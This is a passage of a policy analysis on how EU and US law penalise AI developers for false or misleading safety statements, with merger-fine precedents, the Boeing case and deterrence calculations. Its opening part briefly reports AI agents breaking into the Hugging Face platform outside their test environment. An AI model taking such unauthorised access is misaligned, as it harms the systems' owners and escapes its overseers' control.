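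Virkkunen made that remark in Lisbon, where she also disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on November 6. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

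Article 101 does not punish public statements, such as Anthropic's July count of three incidents. If Anthropic had given the same figure in reply to a formal question about all such incidents, the answer would have been incorrect, and the dispute would have been about whether it had been negligent.

The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If a court took the lawyers' view, a provider could argue that the Commission had no right to ask about the incident, because Article 91 limits requests to information needed to assess compliance. Separately,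 the Commission's full powers over models that were on the market before August 2025 begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

No report of a fine under Article 101 had appeared by early December 2026. Four months is a short time by the Commission's standards. It has enforced another law, the Digital Services Act, against the largest online platforms since April 2023. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach under that law, but fines against only three companies: AliExpress, Temu and X.

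### Three fines in merger cases

EU merger control is a better guide to how the Commission punishes false information. Companies that plan a large merger must describe it to the Commission and answer its questions. If they intentionally or negligently give incorrect or misleading information, the Commission can fine them up to 1 percent of turnover for each infringement.

Facebook told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with those of WhatsApp, which it was about to buy. Two years later WhatsApp announced a privacy policy that allowed users' phone numbers to be linked with their Facebook identities. The Commission concluded that this had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for two infringements, one in the merger notification and one in a reply to a request for information.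 It reduced the fine because Facebook had cooperated. The approval of the merger stood, because it had not depended on the false statement alone.

In January 2017, when General Electric was seeking to buy the blade manufacturer LM Wind, it stated that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. A third party gave the Commission information showing that General Electric was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. The company withdrew its notification and submitted a corrected one, and the Commission approved the deal. In April 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million for the incorrect information.

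Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, had to sell part of its business in 2015 before Merck could take over the company. It did not tell the Commission about iCap, a research project closely linked to that part. The Commission concluded that Sigma-Aldrich had wanted to avoid handing the project to the buyer, Honeywell. The Commission learned of the omission, apparently through Honeywell, after it had approved the deal. In May 2021 it fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for three infringements.

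The legal maximums below are estimates based on the companies' published sales, converted into euros. The estimate for Sigma-Aldrich is the roughest because it uses sales from 2014, the company's last full year of independence.

| Company | Fine | Approximate legal maximum | Fine as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | €110 million | €500 million (two infringements) | 22% |
| General Electric | €52 million | €1 billion (one infringement) | 5% |
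| Sigma-Aldrich | €7.5 million | €63 million (three infringements) | 12% |

The Commission did not come close to the maximum in any of these cases. For an AI company with a turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's higher maximum would be €600 million, and fines at the same shares of it would be between about €30 million and €130 million. Three cases are too few for a forecast, and the Commission might treat false information about a dangerous model more severely than false information about a wind turbine.

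How these falsehoods came to light is less encouraging for AI. WhatsApp's announcement exposed Facebook, which could not use the matching without revealing it. General Electric had to show its turbine to customers, and Honeywell had a commercial interest in iCap. An AI developer that understates its training compute or leaves out an incident may never have to reveal the truth to a customer.

### Why last year's turnover is a weak base

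If a company is growing fast, a maximum fine based on last year's sales is small relative to its current sales. Suppose an AI developer has sales of €5 billion in 2026 and €20 billion in 2027. If the Commission fines it in late 2027, the maximum is 3 percent of the 2026 figure, or €150 million. That is 0.75 percent of its 2027 sales, or less than three days' worth, compared with about eleven days' worth for a company with constant sales. In general, the maximum as a share of current sales is 3 percent divided by the ratio of current sales to last year's.

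A new laboratory with no sales last year faces a maximum fine of €15 million, however capable its model is. SB 53 would not allow a fine against such a laboratory.

A slow case can make up for some of this by raising the maximum fine for a growing company. In EU competition law, the "preceding" year, whose revenue sets the maximum, is the year before the Commission's decision, not the year before the offence. The Commission will probably read Article 101 of the AI Act in the same way. Facebook's revenue was about $7.9 billion in 2013, the year before its false statements, and $27.6 billion in 2016, the year before the fine. Its maximum fine was therefore about three and a half times what it would have been if based on 2013 revenue.

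The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. But a late fine does not help an official who has to decide this year whether to trust a figure, and the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

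## Federal false-statement law and mandatory surveys

The United States has no federal counterpart to SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, but lying to the federal government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. This applies to an AI developer only when it tells the government something. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to answer questions, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department used it to require answers from AI developers.

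### The survey power

Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where he considers it necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. This power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Officials may also inspect books, records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security exercises this power by delegation. Until 2024 the Bureau had mostly run one-off studies of particular industries, including one on artificial intelligence in 1994, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024).

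President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the department to collect information from the companies building the most powerful models. The Bureau sent them a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September, the Bureau proposed making the reporting permanent (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, Federal Register, 2024).

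The proposed rule had two triggers. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California later chose. The other was a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

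A company above either threshold, or planning to cross one within six months, would have had to email the Bureau every quarter. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The questions would have had to cover training activities, security, ownership of the model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Bureau could also have asked about other matters. If an answer was incomplete, the Bureau could have demanded a revised one within 14 days, and it could have demanded clarifications within seven. A company that had reported once and then had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

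The rule also specified how to count operations, which ruled out one way of understating compute. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and the rule counted each such step as two operations. A developer that counted it as one could have reported a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 8 × 10^25, below the threshold, but under the rule that figure would have been wrong. Section 705 allows inspections, but the rule set up no routine check of training logs, so the Bureau would have received a self-reported figure backed by a criminal penalty.

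### The rule and the Act in late 2026

Some critics argued that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law and that the government could not use it to require permanent reporting in peacetime. Bullock thought this was a reasonable objection to the policy but a weak legal argument, because the Act defines national defence very broadly. He noted that none of the leading developers had objected to mandatory reporting in principle, though Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly. Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect soon, unless the next administration changed course.

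President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered a review of what agencies had done under it. The Bureau had not finalised the rule by then and appears not to have done so since, so AI developers do not have to file the quarterly reports.

The revocation did not change section 705 or an older order that delegates the section's power to the Commerce Department, so the Bureau could send developers another one-off survey without reviving the rule. No such survey is publicly known as of late 2026, but this is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because the Bureau chooses the recipients and must keep their answers confidential.

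The Defense Production Act now depends on short extensions. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January and again to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few permanent sections, but section 705 is not among them.

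The latest extension of the Defense Production Act appears to run until December 11, 2026. The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2 expires that day, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the matters the stopgap covers. The administration treated the Act as in force on October 22, when Trump invoked it to support oil production (The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). A separate bill would extend it by five years (Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). If the Act lapses again, the Bureau will lose its power to compel answers, but lies told while it was in force will remain crimes.

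### Silence and lies carry different penalties

Knowingly lying in a federal survey is a felony under 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general federal law against false statements, and 18 U.S.C. 3571 sets the fines. People often quote a maximum of $10,000 or one year in prison for such a lie, but that is the penalty in section 705 for wilfully failing to do what the section requires, such as answering.

| Conduct | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
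|---|---|---|
| Wilfully refusing to answer a survey | $10,000, one year in prison, or both | $10,000 |
| Knowingly and wilfully lying in the answer | Five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or of twice the gain or loss if that is more | $500,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more |

The first row may understate the fines. Section 3571 raises low maximum fines in older statutes unless the statute expressly opts out, so a court could perhaps fine a company up to $200,000 for refusing to answer. Even so, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse than to lie. If it refuses, the government can ask a judge to order an answer. Continued refusal is then contempt of court, which can bring fines that grow daily.

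A fine could be large because the alternative maximum is twice the gain or loss. If a developer's false answer about its security lets it avoid $30 million of work that the government would otherwise have insisted on, the maximum fine is $60 million. If prosecutors cannot establish any gain or loss, the maximum is $500,000.

Prosecutors would have to prove the gain or loss to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, because the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. A judge may also decline to impose a fine based on gain or loss if working out the amount would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. A rise in the company's valuation would rarely count as the gain. Answers to a section 705 survey are confidential, so investors who never saw the lie did not pay more because of it.

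### What the prosecution must prove

Suppose the developer from the earlier example reported its understated compute figure, 9 × 10^25 operations, in a mandatory federal survey. To convict it under the main clause of section 1001, prosecutors would have to prove each of the following beyond a reasonable doubt.

- *The company made a statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction.* An answer to the Bureau's survey qualifies. A blog post normally doesn't, unless the company gives it to an agency that is deciding something.
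- *The statement was false.* The training logs would show this, if investigators can get them and agree on how to count.
- *The falsehood was material.* It need not actually have changed the agency's decision. A number that puts a company below a reporting threshold is an easy case. An incident left out of a list is harder, because it depends on what the agency was using the list for.
- *The speaker knew it was false.* Carelessness is not enough. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, so an executive who tells staff not to show her the total is not safe.
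- *The speaker acted wilfully.* Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that this means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A printed warning on the survey form helps to prove it.

The last two are difficult to apply to a company. A company commits a crime through employees who act within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. At a large developer, a lawyer may sign the form without ever seeing the logs, while the engineer who knows the compute total never sees the form. In that case, it may be that nobody lied. Courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees knew. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to do so in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, because this could make a company liable when nobody in it had a guilty mind.

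Section 1001 is therefore much narrower than the European rule and SB 53, which can both cover careless mistakes. On the facts it has published, Anthropic would have committed no crime if it had given the Bureau its July count of three incidents.

### Estimates, ambiguous questions and half-truths

Engineers often estimate training compute, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the number of chips, the hours they ran and how fully they were used. Suppose the first method gives 9.5 × 10^25 operations and the second gives 1.05 × 10^26. A company that reports the lower number and names the method has told the truth. If it reports the lower number as its best estimate while its engineers consider the higher one more reliable, it has lied about what it believes. That is a crime in principle, but to prove it, prosecutors would probably need an email in which someone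 at the company said the higher number was more reliable.

The strength of a false-statement case can depend on how officials worded the question years earlier, because vague wording favours the company. In *United States v. Migliaccio* (1994), another federal appeals court held that when a question is ambiguous, the government must rule out any reasonable reading that would make the answer correct. If officials asked a developer how many "security incidents" it had last year, it could answer "none" and later explain that it counted only thefts of data. It would have far less room for such an explanation if they asked for "every case in which a model gained access to a computer system outside the test environment".

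The law is unsettled on whether a true but misleading answer counts as a false statement. The Supreme Court most recently addressed the question in *Thompson v. United States* (2025), although that case concerned a different statute, 18 U.S.C. 1014, which forbids false statements made to influence certain financial bodies. Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, took three loans from a bank, for $110,000, $20,000 and $89,000. After the bank failed, he received a bill for about $269,000, including interest. He disputed it and said he had borrowed $110,000, which was the amount of the first loan. A jury convicted him. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the statute does not cover statements that are misleading but true, and it sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether his statements were actually false.

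The decision helps a defendant under section 1001, because that section also uses the word "false". It is consistent with *Bronston v. United States* (1973), which held that a literally true but evasive answer under oath is not perjury. But section 1001 also covers "fraudulent" statements and, in a separate clause, concealing a material fact by a trick, scheme or device, so a prosecutor could argue that a deliberate half-truth falls under either. For concealment, courts generally require a legal duty to disclose, which a mandatory survey question can create.

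The Court also did not say that literal truth always protects a speaker. The meaning of an answer depends on the question. The developer with the 98 percent refusal rate in English has a good argument under *Thompson* if it volunteers that figure to an agency. But "98 percent" is false if the developer gives it in response to a survey that asks for the rate across all languages tested.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

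No AI company is known to have faced a federal criminal charge for deceiving a safety regulator about a model, so the closest precedent comes from aviation. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States under 18 U.S.C. 371, which covers agreements to obstruct an agency's work by deceit. Prosecutors can use this charge when a pattern of deception is easier to prove than a single false statement.

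According to the charge, two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the part of the Federal Aviation Administration that decides how much training pilots need. The alleged deception concerned MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The officials believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed conditions, but Boeing had extended it to low speeds. The officials left MCAS out of their report on pilot training, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

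Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion in return for a deferred prosecution, under which the government would drop the charge after three years of good behaviour. Most of the money was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. The legal maximum was twice that, $487.2 million. The alternative fine worked as intended here because Boeing had itself calculated how much telling the truth would cost.

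The government charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, formerly the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022. Forkner had discovered the change in a simulator in 2016 and written to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The message looks like a confession, but by adding "unknowingly" he denied the state of mind that the crime requires. Prosecutors relied on his conduct afterwards, including what he failed to say.

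In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms that December. In 2025 the department settled for about $1.1 billion, including a second penalty of $243.6 million, more compensation for families and spending on compliance. The judge dismissed the charge at the department's request in November 2025, but criticised the deal. Relatives of the victims asked an appeals court to revive the case.

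Prosecuting an AI developer would probably be harder. Boeing's regulator had specialists, a formal decision to make and a document that the deception had changed. Two crashes also gave investigators a reason to search the company's messages. If an AI developer understated a model's abilities and no harm followed, nothing would prompt the same search.

### When a company sells shares

Securities law gives investors, as well as officials, a reason to check what a company says. Its main anti-fraud provision, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids omitting material facts when the omission makes a statement misleading, so it clearly covers the half-truths that *Thompson* left in doubt. A violation requires intent to deceive, though most courts also accept recklessness.

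Private companies' false claims to investors about their own AI can also lead to fraud charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. He had allegedly told them that AI completed nearly all purchases without human help, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work.

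Listing on a stock exchange adds to a company's legal risk from false statements. To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, and under section 11 of the Securities Act buyers can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that the company meant to deceive. Directors, and the officers who sign, are also liable unless they can show that they investigated reasonably. This gives them a reason to check a safety claim before publishing it, which section 1001 does not. After the listing, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly and annual report. One certificate says that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue or misleading statement. Another covers the company's finances, and wilfully signing it when it is false is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. If the share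 price falls when the truth comes out, investors have a measurable loss to sue over. The SEC can also pay informants a share of what it collects.

But securities law protects investors, so a fact is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. An incident that frightens large customers probably meets this test. A weak refusal rate in one language may not, even if a safety official would care a great deal about it. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances such as "safety is our highest priority". The certificates cover only the filing, so they don't cover a figure that appears only in a risk report on the company's website. Rule 10b-5 can still apply to that figure if it reached the market.

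Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop large models, have been listed in the United States for years. Safety figures are a small part of what such companies tell investors, and only a very large AI problem moves their share prices. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026 in Hong Kong, where local rules apply. Anyone relying on a figure from Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI, should check the SEC's public database, EDGAR, for a registration statement. A press report that a company plans to list creates none of these duties. Companies may also submit a first draft of the statement confidentially and need only make it public 15 days before they start marketing the shares.

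### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered a federal reporting law with its own false-statement rule. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026 (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The draft included audits, whistleblower protections and a civil penalty of $1 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

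The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), resembles SB 53 in its compute threshold and transparency reports but differs in its rule on false statements. A developer may not, in a transparency report, "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject the report must cover.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
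| Where the statement appears | Anywhere | In a transparency report |
| What it concerns | Catastrophic risk, or compliance with the company's framework | Anything the report must cover |
| Careless falsehoods | Punishable if unreasonable | Not punishable |
| Smaller frontier developers | No fine | Same fine as large ones |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, per day |

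The words "false impression" would apply to the developer that published only its 98 percent refusal rate. Because violations would be counted daily, a false rate that stayed in a transparency report for 90 days could cost up to $90 million, if a court agreed that the violation continues for as long as the report is online. Repeating the falsehood in two blog posts would not increase the penalty, because the rule does not cover them.

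The bill has the same good-faith exception as California's law, but the exception adds little because the bill covers only inaccurate statements made "knowingly". A company that knows a statement is inaccurate can hardly have made it in good faith, except perhaps when it rounds a number or simplifies for the public.

Two further provisions penalise false information without mentioning whether the developer knew it was false. A large developer that gives false details in its registration would owe $10,000 a day, but the registration covers names, addresses and owners, not training compute. The largest developers could owe up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in their response to an outside assessor, under an audit system the bill would also create. Confidential incident reports to the Commerce Department have no false-statement rule of their own, but Section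 1001 would apply to them, with its demanding test of knowledge and wilfulness.

Developers would have to report more incidents to the government than under SB 53. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from enforcing their own rules on developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. California would probably lose both its false-statement rules, which are the only such rules that cover careless claims in a blog post or an interview. Laws of general application would still apply, and these should include California's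 Unfair Competition Law.

The June draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, but the pre-emption clause in the July bill has no expiry date. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that even the temporary version drew a protest from more than 200 state legislators of both parties. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept pre-emption only in return for "the strongest possible federal standard". The bill is arguably stronger than California's law on audits and daily penalties, but it is plainly weaker on the accuracy of what companies say outside their formal reports.

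The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would extend incident reporting. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors must reintroduce it. Until some version passes, SB 53 still applies in California.

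## Is the sanction large enough to deter?

Whether a company would be better off lying depends on what it gains from the lie and how likely it is to be penalized, as well as on the maximum fine. Economists have compared these quantities in much the same way since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits.

### The deterrence condition

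Suppose a false report brings a company a gain, G. With detection probability p, someone discovers the falsehood and an enforcer succeeds in sanctioning the company, which then loses S. On average, the lie leaves the company better off by G − pS. Lying is a bad bet when that amount is negative, which means:

p × S > G, or equivalently S > G / p

The expected penalty is p × S. A company with a one-in-ten chance of paying a $10 million fine faces an expected penalty of $1 million, which deters falsehoods worth less than that to it.

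- *The gain (G)* is the difference between the company's position after a false report and its position after a true one. If the company could have launched its model on the same day either way, the gain may be close to zero, however much the model earns.
- *The sanction (S)* is in principle everything the company loses because of the finding against it, including customers. The calculations below start with the fine alone.
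- *The detection probability (p)* combines two hurdles. If a third of false reports come to light, and enforcers win a penalty in a third of those cases, p is about 11 percent.

This version assumes that the company weighs gains against losses, cares only about money, and treats a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. Becker's own version allows for people who fear or enjoy risk. A company that fears risk can be deterred by a smaller penalty than the formula implies, while one that enjoys risk needs a larger penalty. Many people also tell the truth because they think they should. So if the condition fails, a company's figure may still be true, but the threat of a fine gives little reason to believe it.

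If the company must also give up its gain, G, when the lie comes out, the additional sanction must exceed G × (1 − p) / p, where p is the probability of detection. At a detection probability of 10 percent, that is nine times the gain instead of ten. The difference is small because the company still keeps its gain 90 percent of the time.

Doubling the fine has the same effect in this formula as doubling the detection probability, and it is much cheaper for the state. Becker counted the cost of fighting crime as a loss to society alongside the crime itself (Fleury 2019, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*). California gave up the cheaper option of raising the fine when it capped the penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. It can still hire more investigators to improve detection, but even certain detection would not make a single $1 million fine outweigh a gain of $5 million.

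### Fines beside valuation and revenue

Comparing the fines with the companies' size requires care because the published figures vary in quality. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. The number comes from leaked audited documents, which the Financial Times independently verified, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion comes from press reports of a funding round in November 2026, and The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written confirmation from the company.

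Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, citing a Reuters report on a leaked prospectus. Anthropic has since listed on Nasdaq, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives its market value as roughly $1.63 trillion during trading on December 3, 2026. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

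Google's figures are those of its parent company, Alphabet, which reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. On November 19, Nvidia was the third most valuable company in the S&P 500, at $3.6 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, so Alphabet was worth no more than that.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (Nov 2026, unconfirmed) | $1.63 trillion (Dec 3, 2026) | At most $3.6 trillion (Nov 19, 2026) |
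| Revenue in 2025 | $13.1 billion (audited, leaked) | $4.6 billion (leaked prospectus) | $403 billion (audited) |
| Recent revenue rate, per year | $50 billion (end of Sept 2026, unaudited) | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026 × 4, unaudited) | $455 billion (fourth quarter of 2025 × 4, unaudited) |
| **SB 53 cap, per violation** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Share of valuation | 0.00008% | 0.00006% | At least 0.00003% |
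| Share of 2025 revenue | 0.008% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Share of recent revenue rate | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| **EU maximum for a fine in 2026** | $392 million | $138 million | $12.1 billion |
| Share of valuation | 0.03% | 0.008% | At least 0.3% |
| Share of 2025 revenue | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Share of recent revenue rate | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The EU row assumes that the Commission counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, as it does in competition cases.

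A company with revenue of $70 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's rate, takes in $1 million in about seven and a half minutes. The EU maximum penalty for Anthropic is larger but equals only about 18 hours of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

That maximum will soon rise. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If its fourth quarter merely matches its third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and the maximum for a fine imposed in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion, roughly eleven times the maximum for one imposed in 2026 for the same false answer.

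Google faces by far the highest maximum EU fine because the maximum depends on all of Alphabet's sales, most of which come from advertising. Google may gain no more from a falsehood about a Gemini model than Anthropic would from a similar falsehood, but its maximum fine is almost 90 times as large.

A company's accounting method also affects its maximum fine in Europe, which depends on its turnover. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, but Anthropic's produces a higher turnover from the same sale. In September 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent period's sales projected over a year, was $70 billion. That figure was an attempt to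 restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. The correct figure was $50 billion (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

### Why valuation is the wrong yardstick

A credible threat of a $1 million fine can deter a trillion-dollar company from a lie that would gain it $50,000. For a company valued at $1.63 trillion, that fine is proportionate to a 61-cent fine for someone with a million dollars, but this does not settle whether it deters, because the valuation does not appear in the deterrence condition.

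In *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, Friedman (1981) asked whether the rich should pay higher fines. One approach in the economics of law sets the expected punishment equal to the damage done. Another sets it high enough to deter, which depends on the offender's gain. Friedman showed that both are special cases of a more general rule that also counts the cost of punishing. Neither approach makes the fine proportional to the offender's wealth.

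Valuations are also too unstable to use as a base. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on November 25, then rose 65 percent to $122.18 over the next eight days. CNA's $1.63 trillion figure appears to leave out employees' stock options and restricted shares. Including them, as Gulf News did for the first day of trading, would bring the total to about $2.2 trillion.

Valuation matters when a company is selling shares, because a false statement may raise the price buyers pay. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion. If a false safety claim had lifted the price by 1 percent, the sellers would have taken about $800 million more. A company that sold no shares at the time would have gained no cash from the rise, though its executives might still have profited by selling their own shares.

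Revenue is a better guide to how much a company could gain by lying, though still a rough one. A company with large sales usually has more to lose from a delay that a lie would let it avoid.

### What a false report could be worth

A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $70 billion is about to release a model, but a safety test has gone badly. If it reports the true result, it must spend two weeks fixing the safeguards before launching. It instead reports a false result and launches on time.

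Two weeks of revenue come to about $2.7 billion. If the delay would have cost the company all of that, and the detection probability is 10 percent, the sanction must exceed $27 billion to deter. That is 27,000 times the SB 53 cap and about twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A rich developer could pay it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing. But neither SB 53 nor Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows a fine anywhere near $27 billion against Anthropic or OpenAI.

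The assumption behind the $2.7 billion is extreme, because a company keeps selling its old models while it fixes a new one. If the new model would add 10 percent to revenue, a two-week delay costs $270 million. The loss is smaller still if customers wait and buy everything two weeks later, because the company then loses only two weeks' interest. At 10 percent a year, that is about $10 million on the full $2.7 billion.

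| What the falsehood avoids | Gain | Sanction needed if p is 10% | Sanction needed if p is one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing all revenue for two weeks | $2.7 billion | $27 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Losing a 10% increase in revenue for two weeks | $270 million | $2.7 billion | $810 million |
| Receiving all revenue two weeks late | $10 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| Repeating a test that costs $50,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 |

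SB 53's $1 million cap is high enough only in the bottom row. With a single violation and a 10 percent chance of detection, it deters violations that would gain the company up to $100,000. That would cover a fair number of ordinary false claims, such as saying it ran a test that would have taken two engineers a few weeks. The cap does little to deter a company from lying to avoid delaying a launch, unless a court counts many violations.

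Anthropic's maximum EU fine for 2026, $138 million, is large enough to deter a false report in the third row, where the gain is postponed revenue, but it is far below the amounts in the first two rows. At a detection probability of 10 percent, only Google's maximum fine reaches the amount in the second row. The Commission has also fined companies much less than the maximum for false information in merger cases, so a developer may reasonably expect a fine below these maximums.

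Lost revenue overstates lost profit, since a company that sells less also spends less. An AI developer may save only modestly, because it has already contracted for much of its computing. Observer reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027, substantially all for computing and infrastructure.

Competition increases the gain from lying. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic's business will lose to rivals unless it builds AI that improves AI. A company that believes this may fear that a two-week delay would make it lose customers permanently. If it lost 1 percent of $70 billion in annual revenue, it would lose $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years before interest. If a lie to avoid that loss had a 10 percent chance of being detected, the sanction would have to reach $35 billion to deter it.

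Some false statements would be profitable even if they didn't affect a launch. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Over the first nine months, that share came to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but a less scrupulous developer with a similar share of such customers could keep them, claim to be removing them promptly, and gain far more than $1 million.

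### How likely is detection?

Nobody has measured how often false AI safety reports come to light. The best comparison is corporate fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

Undetected fraud is hard to count, so the researchers looked at companies where fraud was unusually likely to come out. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after its work for the energy company Enron led to a criminal indictment. This forced all its clients to find new auditors, who had every reason to expose old frauds before anyone blamed them for missing them. The researchers compared these former clients with other companies.

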